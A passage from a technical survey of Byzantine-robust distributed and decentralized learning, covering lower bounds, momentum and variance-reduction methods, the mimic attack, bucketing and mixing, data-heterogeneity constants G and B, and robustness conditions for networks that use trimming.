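Karimireddy, He and Jaggi also proved that no memoryless method can remove the damage that noise allows, whichever aggregation rule it uses. Two simplified situations with 20 workers show why:

- 16 honest workers send exactly 0 and 4 Byzantine workers send 5. The true gradient is 0.
- All 20 workers are honest, but their gradients are noisy: each worker sends 5 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is 1.

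In both cases the server receives about four 5s and sixteen 0s per round. A server that ignores who sent what must treat the two cases alike, so its output is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, and more rounds do not help. A server that records who sent what can quickly tell them apart, because the same four workers send every 5 in the first case, while in the second the workers sending 5s change from round to round.

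The theorem shows that this causes a permanent error. For any method whose output stays the same when workers swap names within a round, there is some strongly convex problem on which an excess loss of order (b/n)σ²/μ remains, where μ is the curvature. This result applies to the median, the trimmed mean and Krum when they are used on raw gradients.

However, its conditions exclude small groups of Byzantine workers. The number of 5s varies from round to round when all workers are honest, and the Byzantine workers must imitate this variation without ever needing more 5s than there are Byzantine workers. The proof therefore requires b ≥ 4(1 + log t) for t rounds. With b = 4, this condition holds only for a single round, and 1,000 rounds need 32 Byzantine workers. The theorem therefore does not cover the running example, although this looks like a limit of the proof technique rather than a sign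 that small groups are safe.

Records help only if the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. If the attacker can corrupt a different set of workers in each round, as Chen and colleagues allowed, the lower bound applies even to algorithms that keep records. A guarantee that relies on records therefore requires workers to have stable identities, for example through registration before training.

The most direct way to use history is to look for workers whose errors do not cancel. In 2018, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li published a filter for convex losses that tracks workers across rounds. This works because a steady bias adds up faster than independent noise. After t rounds, an honest worker's summed noise is typically about σ√t, whereas a shift of zσ per round adds up to zσt. A shift of 0.16σ, the size that captured the median above, reaches three standard deviations of the summed noise after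 about 350 rounds.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi object that the proof of a later extension to non-convex losses assumes the noise never exceeds a fixed bound, which excludes even Gaussian noise. They also object that the algorithm either permanently removes suspected workers or resets its list of suspects at intervals that the operator must tune. Filters of this kind also depend on honest workers sharing one distribution. An honest worker with unusual data deviates in the same direction every round, so its summed deviation grows as fast as an attacker's.

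### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

Local momentum uses history without expelling anyone. The running average that honest worker i sends in round t is

mᵢ,ₜ = β·mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gᵢ,ₜ

The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Written out, the average gives weight (1 − β)βᵏ to the gradient from k rounds ago. If the noise in different rounds is independent with variance σ², the variances add with squared weights, and over a long run the variance of the message is

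(1 − β)²·σ²·(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)²σ²/(1 − β²) = σ²·(1 − β)/(1 + β)

At β = 0.9 the factor is 0.1/1.9, or 1/19. The standard deviation of the honest messages falls from 3 to about 0.69, so a false message that was one standard deviation from the mean, close enough to go undetected, is now more than four away. An attacker can shrink the shift to match, but a smaller shift does less harm.

The price is delay. The average age of the gradients in the message is

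Σₖ k(1 − β)βᵏ = β/(1 − β)

which is 9 rounds at β = 0.9. At β = 0.99, the variance falls to 1/199 of σ² but the average age rises to 99 rounds.

For i.i.d. data, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that momentum removes the permanent error. Ignoring the aggregation rule's constant, the average squared gradient after T rounds is of order √((σ²/T)(1/n + b/n)), which goes to zero as T grows. With n = 20 workers, b = 4 of them Byzantine, 1/n + b/n is 0.25, compared with 0.05 without attackers, so a run needs about five times as many rounds.

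They tested momentum by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and batches of 32. Momentum generally improved all five robust rules, and centred clipping came close to the accuracy of training without attackers, even against the *A Little Is Enough* attack. However, their proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, so it does not cover this experiment, where 20% were Byzantine.

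Ruan and colleagues ran experiments that separate the effects of noise from the effects of differences in data. They trained a digit classifier on 17 workers with no attack. When the workers held similar data but used batches of one image, robust rules without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. When the workers held very different data and used batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference and the gap remained. Momentum averages gradients over time, so it removes errors that change from round to round but not the effect of a worker's unusual data, which are the same in every round.

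### Reducing the noise at its source

Variance reduction, the other repair, changes how workers estimate their gradients. It works because the gradient on one example usually changes little when the parameters move a little. Suppose a data point z contributes the gradient θ − z. The gradient is noisy because z varies between examples, but when θ moves from 2.0 to 1.9, the gradient changes by −0.1 for every example. A worker with a good gradient estimate can therefore measure this change on a few examples and add it to the estimate without adding noise. In a real model the changes differ between examples, but they shrink as the steps get smaller.

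Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) used this idea in Byz-VR-MARINA, which they introduced in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*. In most rounds, each honest worker computes gradients on a mini-batch at both the old and the new parameters, and adds the difference to the server's previous aggregate. The worker can compress this difference to save bandwidth. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, every honest worker sends the exact gradient over all of its data so errors do not pile up.

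With 50,000 examples per worker, batches of 100 and no compression, about one round in 500 uses exact gradients. Each worker computes an average of close to 300 example gradients per round instead of 100. The two mini-batch gradients account for about 200 of these, and the exact rounds add an average of 100 per round.

Byrd-SAGA, an earlier method from 2020, combined variance reduction with the geometric median. Its proof covers only strongly convex losses, and Gorbunov and colleagues point out that with identical data its guaranteed convergence is slower than that of the same variance-reduction technique on a single machine. The theory of Byz-VR-MARINA covers non-convex losses and does not need a uniform bound on the noise variance, but it requires each worker to have a finite, fixed dataset and the loss on each example to be smooth.

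Rounds that use exact gradients take a lot of computation when datasets are large. Li and colleagues avoid them in Byz-VR-DM21, the 2026 method with compressed messages mentioned in the last section. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients. Before adding a new gradient, it corrects the average for the latest parameter update by comparing gradients on the same examples at the old and new parameters. It then averages the result a second time and sends the server only the largest changes.

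For reducing noise alone, adding a second average (double momentum) is almost the same as using a larger β. Li and colleagues show that, without the correction, the second average roughly halves the noise variance when β is close to 1. At β = 0.9, the variance factor falls from 1/19 to about 1/38, but the average age doubles from 9 rounds to 18. A single average with an age of 18 rounds has a factor of 1/37. In the theory, the advantage of double momentum is a smaller error from compression.

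The leading terms of the published bounds show how the number of rounds grows when the target for the gradient's length is ten times smaller. When data differ between workers, the bounds also include an error floor, given here for B = 0 and up to constants.

| Method | Growth in rounds | Exact gradients needed | Floor from differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local momentum | 10,000-fold | No | κG² |
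| Byz-VR-DM21 | 1,000-fold | No | κG² |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | 100-fold | Occasionally | κG² × (dataset size / batch size) |

With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, the last floor is 500 times as large as the others. Byz-VR-MARINA is therefore most attractive when workers hold nearly identical data. When their data differ, it converges quickly but may have a worse guarantee, although the bound may be loose.

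Li and colleagues compared the methods on a small classification problem with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, under four attacks. Byz-VR-DM21 converged quickly and kept the variance of the honest workers' messages consistently low. Byz-VR-MARINA could also converge quickly but fluctuated strongly under attack. The model was a regularised logistic regression, which is far easier to train than a large network.

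Both methods above assume that all workers take part in every round. If the server samples 5 of the 20 workers each time, Byzantine workers form a majority of the sample in about 3% of rounds, and no aggregation rule helps then. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) extends Byz-VR-MARINA to this case by clipping the gradient differences. Honest workers' differences are small when the parameters have moved little, so clipping limits what a Byzantine majority can do in one round.

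### The running example with and without momentum

The unified bound from the last section roughly shows how much momentum helps. The running example uses the trimmed mean, with κ = 2.67, σ² = 9, G² = 0.3 and B = 0. The floor is κ(σ² + G²) without momentum and κG² with the momentum schedule that Ruan and colleagues prescribe. The rows for a fixed β use the reduced variance in place of σ² and ignore the delay, so they are estimates rather than proven bounds.

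| Honest messages | Remaining noise variance | Floor for the squared gradient, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mini-batch gradients | 9 | 24.8 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Momentum, β = 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Momentum, β approaching 1 on the prescribed schedule | 0 in the limit | 0.8 |

Without momentum, noise accounts for 97% of the floor, so a better match between the workers' data would hardly lower it, but larger batches would. Reducing the noise variance to 0.3, equal to G², requires either batches 30 times as large or momentum with β of about 0.935, which has an average delay of 14.5 rounds. Momentum takes much less computation if the run can tolerate that delay.

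The last row's guarantee does not apply if β is fixed at 0.9 regardless of the run's length. Ruan and colleagues set β = 1 − 32ηL, where η is the step size and L the smoothness constant, and shrink η in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With the largest step size they permit, β is 0.9 for a run of 100 rounds and 0.99 for a run of 10,000.

### Independent noise and a slowly changing gradient

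The factor of 1/19 holds only if the noise is independent from round to round. If a worker's successive batches overlap, or its samples come from one continuous trajectory, the errors in successive gradients tend to point the same way, and averaging cancels less of them. Averaging would not reduce noise that was identical in every round, however close β is to 1.

Momentum also requires a gradient that changes little during the delay. If the true gradient drifts by 0.1 per round, an average with an age of 9 rounds is off by 0.9, more than the 0.69 of noise that remains at β = 0.9. All honest workers share this error, so their messages cluster around an outdated gradient, and a robust rule will return that gradient.

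Ruan and colleagues control the drift through their schedule for the step size. For an L-smooth loss, a step that moves the parameters by η‖v‖ changes the gradient by at most Lη‖v‖. Over an average delay of β/(1 − β) rounds, with η = (1 − β)/(32L), the gradient changes by at most β/32, or about 3%, of the longest recent update. This calculation assumes that the gradient changes only because the parameters move. The correction in variance reduction has the same limit, because it measures how the gradient on given examples responds to new parameters and misses any change in the distribution of the examples. If the loss itself changes between rounds, smaller steps do not slow that change, and a larger β makes the messages more out of date.

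## Measuring how far the honest workers' data differ

Momentum removes the noise term from the error floor but leaves κG², the term caused by differences between the workers' data. Suppose seven workers train a model with one parameter. Five are honest and send exact gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, where the 6 comes from a worker with unusual data. The target is their average, 2. The two Byzantine workers each send 1.

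The server now has six 1s and a 6, so the median is 1. The trimmed mean, which drops the two smallest and the two largest values, is also 1, and so are the results of Krum and the geometric median. All four rules ignore the only worker with unusual data, and neither Byzantine message is an outlier that the server could detect. The plain average is 12/7, or about 1.71, which is closer to the target than the result of any of these four rules.

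### The mimic attack

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced the mimic attack, which exploits this weakness. All Byzantine workers send copies of the same honest worker's message. The server cannot tell the copies from the original, so it has no grounds for removing them. The attackers can copy any honest worker, but they do more damage if they first watch the honest messages for about one pass over the data and find the direction in which those messages vary most. They then copy the worker whose messages lie furthest along that direction.

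Karimireddy and his co-authors trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. To make the honest workers' data differ, they sorted the images by digit and gave each honest worker one consecutive block, so most saw only one or two digits. A separate test had no Byzantine workers and used data in which each digit was rarer than the one before.

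| Rule | Similar data, mimic attack | Different data, mimic attack | Different data, rare digits, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| Krum | 90% | 37% | 90% |
| Median | 91% | 64% | 80% |
| Geometric median | 93% | 79% | 83% |
| Centred clipping | 93% | 92% | 99% |

The plain average performed well because five copies among 25 messages move it only a fifth of the way towards the copied worker's message. Centred clipping did almost as well, but Karimireddy and colleagues leave open how to set its clipping radius automatically.

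The losses in the last column resemble those from batches of one image in the previous section, where the median learned only the common digits. Larger batches fix that problem when workers hold similar data, but they do not help here, because a worker that holds only 3s computes its gradient from 3s alone at any batch size.

### Two possible honest groups

The seven messages in the opening example could also have come from a different Byzantine pair, the worker that sent 6 and one of those that sent 1. The honest average would then be 1 instead of 2. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its output is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Keeping records helped against noise but does not help here, because the same worker sends 6 in every round in both cases.

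The argument also applies to a whole training run. Suppose that, in the running example of 20 workers, 16 have the loss θ²/2 and 4 have the loss (θ − 1)²/2. If those 4 are Byzantine and invented their loss, the honest workers' average loss is lowest at θ = 0. If they are honest and 4 of the other 16 are Byzantine, it is lowest at θ = 1/4. Training must end at least 1/8 away from one of these two points, so the excess loss in that case is at least ½ · (1/8)² = 1/128.

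The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues gives exactly this result. With B = 0, the bound is (1/8μ) · bG²/(n − 2b), and the example has μ = 1 and G² = 3/16.

No algorithm can remove this part of the error floor. Measured by the squared gradient, it is G²/12 when B = 0 and 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine. The floor proven for the trimmed mean is 2.67G², 32 times as high. Better aggregation rules and sharper proofs can lower the proven floor only as far as G²/12.

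### Why least squares needs B

Earlier theorems for differing data used G alone, so they required the spread of the honest gradients to stay below G² at every θ. Allouah and colleagues show that this condition fails for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning problems.

Suppose a model predicts x₂ from x₁ with the loss ½(θx₁ − x₂)². Half of the honest workers hold the data point (1, 0), so their gradient is θ. The other half hold (0, 1), so their gradient is always 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. The squared average gradient is also θ²/4, so the spread satisfies the bound G² + B²‖∇R(θ)‖² with G = 0 and B = 1.

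For convex worker losses, Allouah and colleagues give a formula for constants that always work, provided the average loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ:

G² = 2 · (average of ‖∇Rᵢ(θ*)‖² over the honest workers), B² = 2L_max/μ − 1

Here θ* minimizes the average loss, and L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest worker's loss. In the least-squares example, L_max = 1 and μ = 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

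L_max is never smaller than μ, so the formula never gives a B² below 1. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 20, the trimmed mean's proven κ requires B² below 0.375, so the formula cannot establish a guarantee for that run. With one Byzantine worker, the formula can establish a guarantee if L_max is less than about 1.9 times μ.

### The breakdown point under differing data

The three-step derivation of the error floor needs κB² < 1. For a rule with the best possible constant, κ = b/(n − 2b), this becomes

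bB²/(n − 2b) < 1, or (2 + B²)b < n, or b/n < 1/(2 + B²)

With 4 Byzantine workers out of 20, b/n is 1/5, so B² must be below 3.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine workers allowed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1 |

Allouah and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every algorithm. A simplified version of their argument shows why 4 Byzantine workers out of 20 are too many at B² = 3. Suppose that 12 workers have a constant loss, so their gradient is always 0. Of the other eight, four have the loss θ²/2 and four have the loss (θ − z)²/2, and either group of four may be the Byzantine workers.

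Each possible honest group then has 12 workers that send 0 and 4 that send some gradient g. Their average is g/4 and their spread is 3g²/16, which is three times the squared average, so the assumption holds with B² = 3 and G = 0 for every z. The honest minimum is at 0 in one case and at z in the other. The attacker can make z as far from 0 as it likes, so the error has no limit.

In an experiment on MNIST, 10 honest workers each held images of a single digit, and between 1 and 9 Byzantine workers sent their gradients with the sign reversed. Four robust rules, each with a mixing step described below, consistently failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. But the rules have a higher κ than the best possible value, so their guarantees end before the theoretical breakdown point. The failure could therefore come from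 the rules as well as the problem.

Even below the breakdown point, a larger B slows the guaranteed convergence. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the guaranteed convergence speed is proportional to 1 − κB², so at κB² = 2/3 a run may need three times as many rounds as with B = 0. It is an open question whether every robust method must slow down in this way.

### How much a weaker rule adds to the floor

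The lower bound of Allouah and colleagues applies even to the best possible algorithm. Weaker rules can do worse, as Ruan and colleagues showed in April 2026 with the artificial rule described earlier.

To see how that rule works when B = 0, suppose two honest workers have gradients θ + G and θ − G, so the average is θ and the spread is G². The output of an aggregation rule with constant κ may differ from the average by up to √κ·G. If the rule always outputs θ − √κ·G, training stops at θ = √κ·G, where the output is zero and the squared gradient is κG². With κ = 2.67, the squared gradient is eight times as large as with the best possible κ of 1/3.

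Ruan and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues (2025) with an earlier lower bound of order κG² for B = 0, and Gupta and colleagues (2025) with the upper bound κG²/(1 − κB²) for exact gradients. They prove a lower bound that includes B and matches this upper bound.

A simulation tested the formula with 20 honest workers and a rule that errs by exactly as much as κ allows. The final error grew with B² for κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The design only works for B² below 14/6, so κB² never exceeded 0.47 and the simulation did not cover values near 1, where the formula predicts a steep rise in error.

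They also trained classifiers on MNIST and the harder CIFAR-10, with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The data differed strongly between workers, and each batch held only one image for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. Momentum helped under three attacks, including *A Little Is Enough*, but the results still fell short of a baseline that averaged only the honest workers. This agrees qualitatively with the theory but does not test the size of the floor, because the experiments varied how the classes were divided between workers rather than varying G and B directly.

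### Estimating G and B

G and B are hard to calculate exactly because the assumption covers every possible θ. Allouah and colleagues estimate them with the following procedure:

1. Train the model without Byzantine workers to find the minimum θ*.
2. Choose a distant starting point, with every parameter set to 10,000 in their experiment, and mark 101 evenly spaced points on the line from there to θ*.
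3. At each point, compute the spread of the honest gradients and the squared length of their average.
4. For each of 100 candidate values of B², find the smallest G² that satisfies the assumption at all 101 points. Keep the pair that gives the lowest floor.

Suppose, for illustration, that measurements at three points give squared average gradients of 0, 1 and 10, with spreads of 0.3, 0.8 and 5. A larger B² then allows a smaller G², but it also brings κB² closer to 1:

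| Candidate B² | Smallest G² that fits | Floor with the best κ (0.33) | Floor with the trimmed mean's proven κ (2.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 13.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | No guarantee |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | No guarantee |

Allouah and colleagues use the best possible κ to choose the pair, which here gives B² = 0.5. The theorem for the trimmed mean gives no guarantee at B² = 0.5, and the best pair for that rule is B = 0 and G² = 5. An operator should therefore search for the pair using the κ of the aggregation rule that the run will use.

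The estimates are not proofs, because gradients may differ more away from the line, where training may also pass. The workers should compute the gradients on all their data, because mini-batch noise would add to the measured spread.

Measuring the spread is harder when there are Byzantine workers, because Step 1 requires a run without them. A server could compute the spread of every possible group of 16 workers out of 20 and take the largest. One of the 4,845 groups is the honest one, so the result is never too low for the point measured, but a single Byzantine worker can make it arbitrarily high. If the server takes the smallest spread instead, the result can be too low. In the opening example, the five most similar messages are all 1s and have no spread, while the true honest spread is 4.

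A safer option is for the operator to measure G and B on machines they control, splitting the data the way they expect it to be split among the real workers. The guarantee then depends on how closely the trial resembles the real run.

### Averaging messages before aggregation

Bucketing, the repair that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, makes the messages more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In every round, the server:

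1. shuffles the messages and divides them into buckets of s messages each;
2. averages the messages in each bucket;
3. applies the robust rule to the bucket averages.

Averaging messages in buckets of size s divides the variance between honest buckets by s, but one Byzantine message can corrupt a whole bucket. With 20 workers, b = 4 of them Byzantine, pairing the messages gives ten buckets, of which at most four are corrupted. Groups of three would give seven buckets, and a majority of four could be corrupted, so s can be at most 2.

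In the example from the section on aggregation rules, eight honest workers send −1, while the other eight and all four Byzantine workers send 1. The honest average is 0, but the median of all 20 messages is 1. If the server first pairs the messages at random and averages each pair, many pairs contain a −1 and a 1 and so average to 0. The median of the ten pair averages is then 0 in about 92% of rounds.

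When workers held different data and faced the mimic attack, buckets of two raised accuracy from 37% to 53% with Krum, from 64% to 79% with the median and from 79% to 91% with the geometric median. In the test with rare digits and no attack, bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 80% to 96%. In a wider test, bucketing improved accuracy for almost every combination of rule and attack, including attacks where momentum alone was not enough.

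The theory does not cover the Krum result, because it requires fewer than a quarter of the buckets to be corrupted, and 5 Byzantine workers could corrupt 5 of the 13. Where the theory applies, it bounds the error on average over the random shuffles, whereas a (b, κ)-robust rule's bound holds in every round.

*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, from the 2023 paper *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids the randomness. The server replaces each message with the average of the n − b messages closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the same example, each worker that sent 1 has twelve 1s and four −1s among its 16 nearest messages, so its new value is 0.5. Each worker that sent −1 has eight of each, so its new value is 0. The median falls from 1 to 0.5, and the squared error from 1 to 0.25.

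Allouah and colleagues report that mixing changes a rule's constant from κ to something on the order of (b/n)(κ + 1). This helps the median most when attackers are rare, because the median's own κ does not shrink with b/n. Mixing takes about as much computation as Krum, since the server must compare every pair of messages.

Mixing cannot help in the opening example. It changes the 6 to 2 and leaves the six 1s as they are, so the median is still 1. A (b, κ)-robust rule has to return 1 for those messages because the worker that sent 6 could be Byzantine.

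### Splitting long gradients

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting*, found two ways aggregation rules fail when data differ. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% Byzantine workers, rules designed to keep all honest gradients also admitted many more Byzantine ones. Rules that keep fewer gradients excluded the attackers but lost honest gradients needed to train the model.

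The number of parameters contributes to the first failure. If two honest gradients differ by 1 in each of a million coordinates, the distance between them is 1,000. A false message can therefore change one coordinate by 1,000 without being further away than an honest one. Gradient splitting tries to make such changes easier to detect:

1. The server randomly divides the coordinates into p groups and cuts every message into the same p pieces.
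2. For each group, it applies a robust rule to the workers' pieces to get a reference.
3. It measures how far each worker's piece is from the reference and adds up the worker's distances over all groups.
4. It averages the complete messages of the n − b workers with the lowest totals.

The server uses the robust rule only to choose workers, so the final average can include unusual honest gradients. The bound on the permanent squared error is of order

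(D² + σ²) · (1 + (n − b + 1)/p) · (1 + λ² + 1/(n − b)) · b²/(n − b)²

where D is the largest distance between any honest worker's true gradient and the average, and λ measures the quality of the robust rule. With 20 workers and b = 4, the factor that contains p falls from 18 for uncut gradients to about 1.02 for 1,000 pieces.

The bound does not contradict the lower bounds above, because D limits how far the most unusual honest worker differs, whereas G limits an average over all honest workers. It may appear to beat them because its last factor, 1/16 in this case, is squared, while they shrink only in proportion to b/n. Step 3 of the method also has a weakness, because a Byzantine worker that stays close to the reference in most pieces can deviate a long way in one and still have a low total.

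### Clustering workers and using trusted data

With clustering, the server groups workers whose gradients or locally trained models are similar, discards outliers, and trains a separate model for each group with a robust rule, so no single model has to suit every worker. Karimireddy and colleagues cite Ghosh and colleagues (2019) and Sattler and colleagues (2020) for such methods.

However, Byzantine workers can take over a smaller group more easily. If 16 honest workers form two groups of eight and 4 Byzantine workers join one of them, the Byzantine workers make up a third of that group. With four groups of four, they would make up half, and no guarantee is possible for that group. An honest worker whose data resemble no other worker's still looks like an outlier.

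The server can use a small trusted dataset to decide cases that the workers' messages alone leave unresolved. It computes a gradient on the trusted data, or tests whether each worker's update lowers the loss on them, and gives more weight to workers that do well. In the opening example, the server has to decide between honest averages of 1 and 2. If single-example gradients have a standard deviation of 3, the average over 144 trusted examples has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the server chooses the value nearer to that average, it will be right about 98% of the time.

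Checking gradients against trusted data works only if those data have the same mix as the honest workers' data. If they lack the cases that the fifth worker holds, the trusted gradient will be near 1 and the server will reject that worker's gradient of 6 even more strongly. Ruan and colleagues note that clean data are often unavailable, and that trust scores fall outside the (b, κ)-robust framework, so the framework's theorems do not cover them. Liu and colleagues add that keeping a validation set on the server compromises the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

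### When different data do no harm

Exact recovery is possible if the honest workers' losses are redundant enough. Under the condition Gupta and Vaidya stated in *Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2020), the total loss of any n − 2b honest workers must have the same minimum points as the total loss of all honest workers. In the running example, any 12 of the 16 honest workers must lead to the same best model as all 16.

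If that model is unique, a server that knows every worker's reported loss can find it. The server looks for a group of 16 workers in which every subgroup of 12 has the same minimum. The 16 honest workers pass this test, so at least one such group exists. Any group of 16 contains at least 12 honest workers, since only 4 are Byzantine. In a group that passes, those 12 have the same minimum as the group and, by redundancy, as all the honest workers, so the server gets the right answer even if the group includes attackers. The search is impractical, because the server might have to check 4,845 groups with 1,820 subgroups each, but it proves that recovery is possible.

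Redundancy does not require identical data. If every worker's data follow the same noiseless linear relationship, workers with different inputs still share the same best model, as long as any 12 of them together have enough data to determine it. The opening example fails the condition because the average gradient of three honest workers depends on whether they include the one that sends 6.

Large neural networks may come close to redundancy. If a model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data perfectly, all honest gradients are zero at the same point, so the assumption on their spread can hold with G = 0. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with momentum then reaches a point where the gradient is zero, despite Byzantine workers, if B² is below n/(60cb), where c is a constant that describes the aggregation rule in their framework. With 4 Byzantine workers out of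 20, B² must be below 1/(12c), which is far stricter than the limit of 3 set by the breakdown point.

In their MNIST experiments, widening the network reduced the measured B². They argue that G = 0 typically holds in realistic settings, but it cannot hold when honest workers label the same input differently, because no model can fit both labels.

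## Checking the network when there is no trusted server

The guarantees so far rely on an honest server that receives one message from every worker. Without a server, agents in a network send their models to their neighbours, and each agent combines the models it receives. A Byzantine agent can send different models to different neighbours, and an honest agent sees only what its own neighbours send it. Honest agents therefore have to agree with each other as well as learn a good model, and a guarantee depends on both the data and how the agents are connected.

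### Learning from neighbours

Each honest agent i keeps its own copy xᵢ of the parameters. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, describe one round of learning as follows:

1. The agent computes a gradient gᵢ on its own data and takes a local step to xᵢ − ηgᵢ.
2. It sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs.
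3. It replaces its model with a weighted average of its own result and the ones it received. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1.

Some methods average first and take the gradient step afterwards.

Cooperation matters most when agents hold different data. In one test, ten honest agents each held images of a single handwritten digit. Agents that trained alone reached 10% accuracy, while agents that averaged with their neighbours reached 92%. When the agents held similar data, training alone gave 90%. When data differ, an attacker can therefore do great harm just by cutting an agent off from its neighbours.

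The trimmed version replaces the average in Step 3 with a trimmed mean of the neighbours' values, and the agent always keeps its own value in the average. The agent needs more than 2b neighbours, of whom at most b may be Byzantine.

Suppose b = 1 and the agent's own value is 2. Three honest neighbours send 1, 3 and 5, and a Byzantine neighbour sends 4. The agent drops 1 and 5 and averages 2, 3 and 4 to get 3. The false 4 has survived, but it lies between the two honest values that the agent dropped and equals ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 5. The result is therefore also

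⅓ · 2 + ⅓ · 3 + 1/12 · 1 + ¼ · 5 = 3

which is a weighted average of honest values only.

Yang and Bajwa (2017), in *ByRDiE*, show that trimming always keeps an agent within the range of the honest values. As with the trimmed mean at a server, a Byzantine value can survive only if the agent has dropped at least one honest value from each end, so the surviving value lies between two honest ones. An attacker can still shift weight from one honest value to another.

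The argument covers one parameter at a time, and the weights can differ between parameters, so the whole model need not be a weighted average of honest models. The Rutgers slides *Adversarial-resilient Machine Learning for the Internet-of-Things* (2021) describe this as the challenge in analysing methods that trim all parameters at once.

### What the early network methods assumed

Sundaram and Gharesifard, like Su and Vaidya before them, assumed exact gradients of fixed local functions but did not assume i.i.d. data. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) object that this work requires very dense networks, proves convergence only in the limit if at all, and gives no evidence that agents do better than they would alone.

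ByRDiE was an attempt to make this kind of method practical for machine learning. Earlier algorithms for whole vectors could require each agent to have a number of neighbours proportional to the number of parameters, which is unworkable for a model with a million parameters. Yang and Bajwa instead had the network train one parameter at a time, with trimming, while the others stay fixed.

ByRDiE assumes that every agent computes an exact gradient on all of its local data and that all training samples are i.i.d. across the network. Trimming gives the agents' losses unknown weights, but i.i.d. data makes those losses nearly identical, so every weighting leads to nearly the same model.

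The weights still affect how much data the network effectively uses. If each honest agent holds N examples and the weights are αⱼ, the effective number of examples is N/Σαⱼ², and the excess loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. Sixteen honest agents with 1,000 examples each have 16,000 effective examples if they are weighted equally. If all the weight is split evenly among four of them, the effective number is 4,000. If one agent has all the weight, it is 1,000, the same as for an agent training alone.

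Training one parameter at a time requires a lot of coordination (*Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, 2019). Yang and Bajwa (2019) therefore introduced BRIDGE, a gradient-descent method that scales better to large models, with theory for strongly convex losses. Wu and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on Byrd-TD, describe BRIDGE as deterministic gradient descent, so it too needs exact gradients.

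### Which networks survive trimming

Trimming can stop honest agents from agreeing even when nobody attacks. Suppose eight honest agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. The first group holds the value 0 and the second holds 1. With b = 1, an agent in the first group receives three 0s and a 1, drops the 1 and a 0, and stays at 0. The second group stays at 1 for the same reason.

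A common condition that rules this out is (2F + 1)-robustness, where F is the number of Byzantine agents to tolerate. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, disjoint groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. In the example above, every agent has only one neighbour outside its group, but for F = 1 the condition requires at least one agent to have three or more.

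Three outside neighbours are enough because at most one is Byzantine and the other two are honest. Trimming removes only one value from each end, so it cannot remove the other group's influence. Five agents all linked to each other form a 3-robust network because, in any two separate groups, the smaller has at most two members, so each of them has at least three neighbours outside it.

A network of 20 agents, 4 of them Byzantine, must be 9-robust. Linking every pair of agents makes it 10-robust, which is enough. With 5 Byzantine agents, the network would have to be 11-robust. That is impossible with 20 agents, because if they are split into two groups of 10, no agent can have more than 10 neighbours in the other group.

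Checking the condition is hard for other networks. With twenty agents, there are already about 1.7 billion pairs of groups to check. Lee and Panagou report that verification is coNP-complete, so one bad pair is enough to show that a network fails, but no known method can quickly rule out bad pairs in every large network. ByRDiE uses a related condition, which requires that some group of at least b + 1 agents still have a path to everyone else after the Byzantine agents and up to b further incoming links of every honest agent are removed. Yang and Bajwa left finding an efficient check as an open problem, but observed that random networks typically pass if agents have enough neighbours relative to the number of Byzantine agents.

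The median can fail in better-connected networks. Wu, Chen and Ling describe six honest agents in two groups of three, one group at z₁ and the other at z₂. Each agent has links to both others in its group and to two agents in the other group. An agent at z₁ therefore sees three z₁s, including its own, and two z₂s. The median is z₁, so the agent never moves.

He et al. saw this kind of failure in training. They connected two groups of agents by a single link and trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without any attackers. When the agents had similar data and used either trimming or the geometric median, the average of one group's models was over 80% accurate. The average of both groups' models was less than 30% accurate, because the groups had settled on different solutions. Agents therefore need a well-connected network even when their data are similar.

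### Why agents can agree on the wrong average

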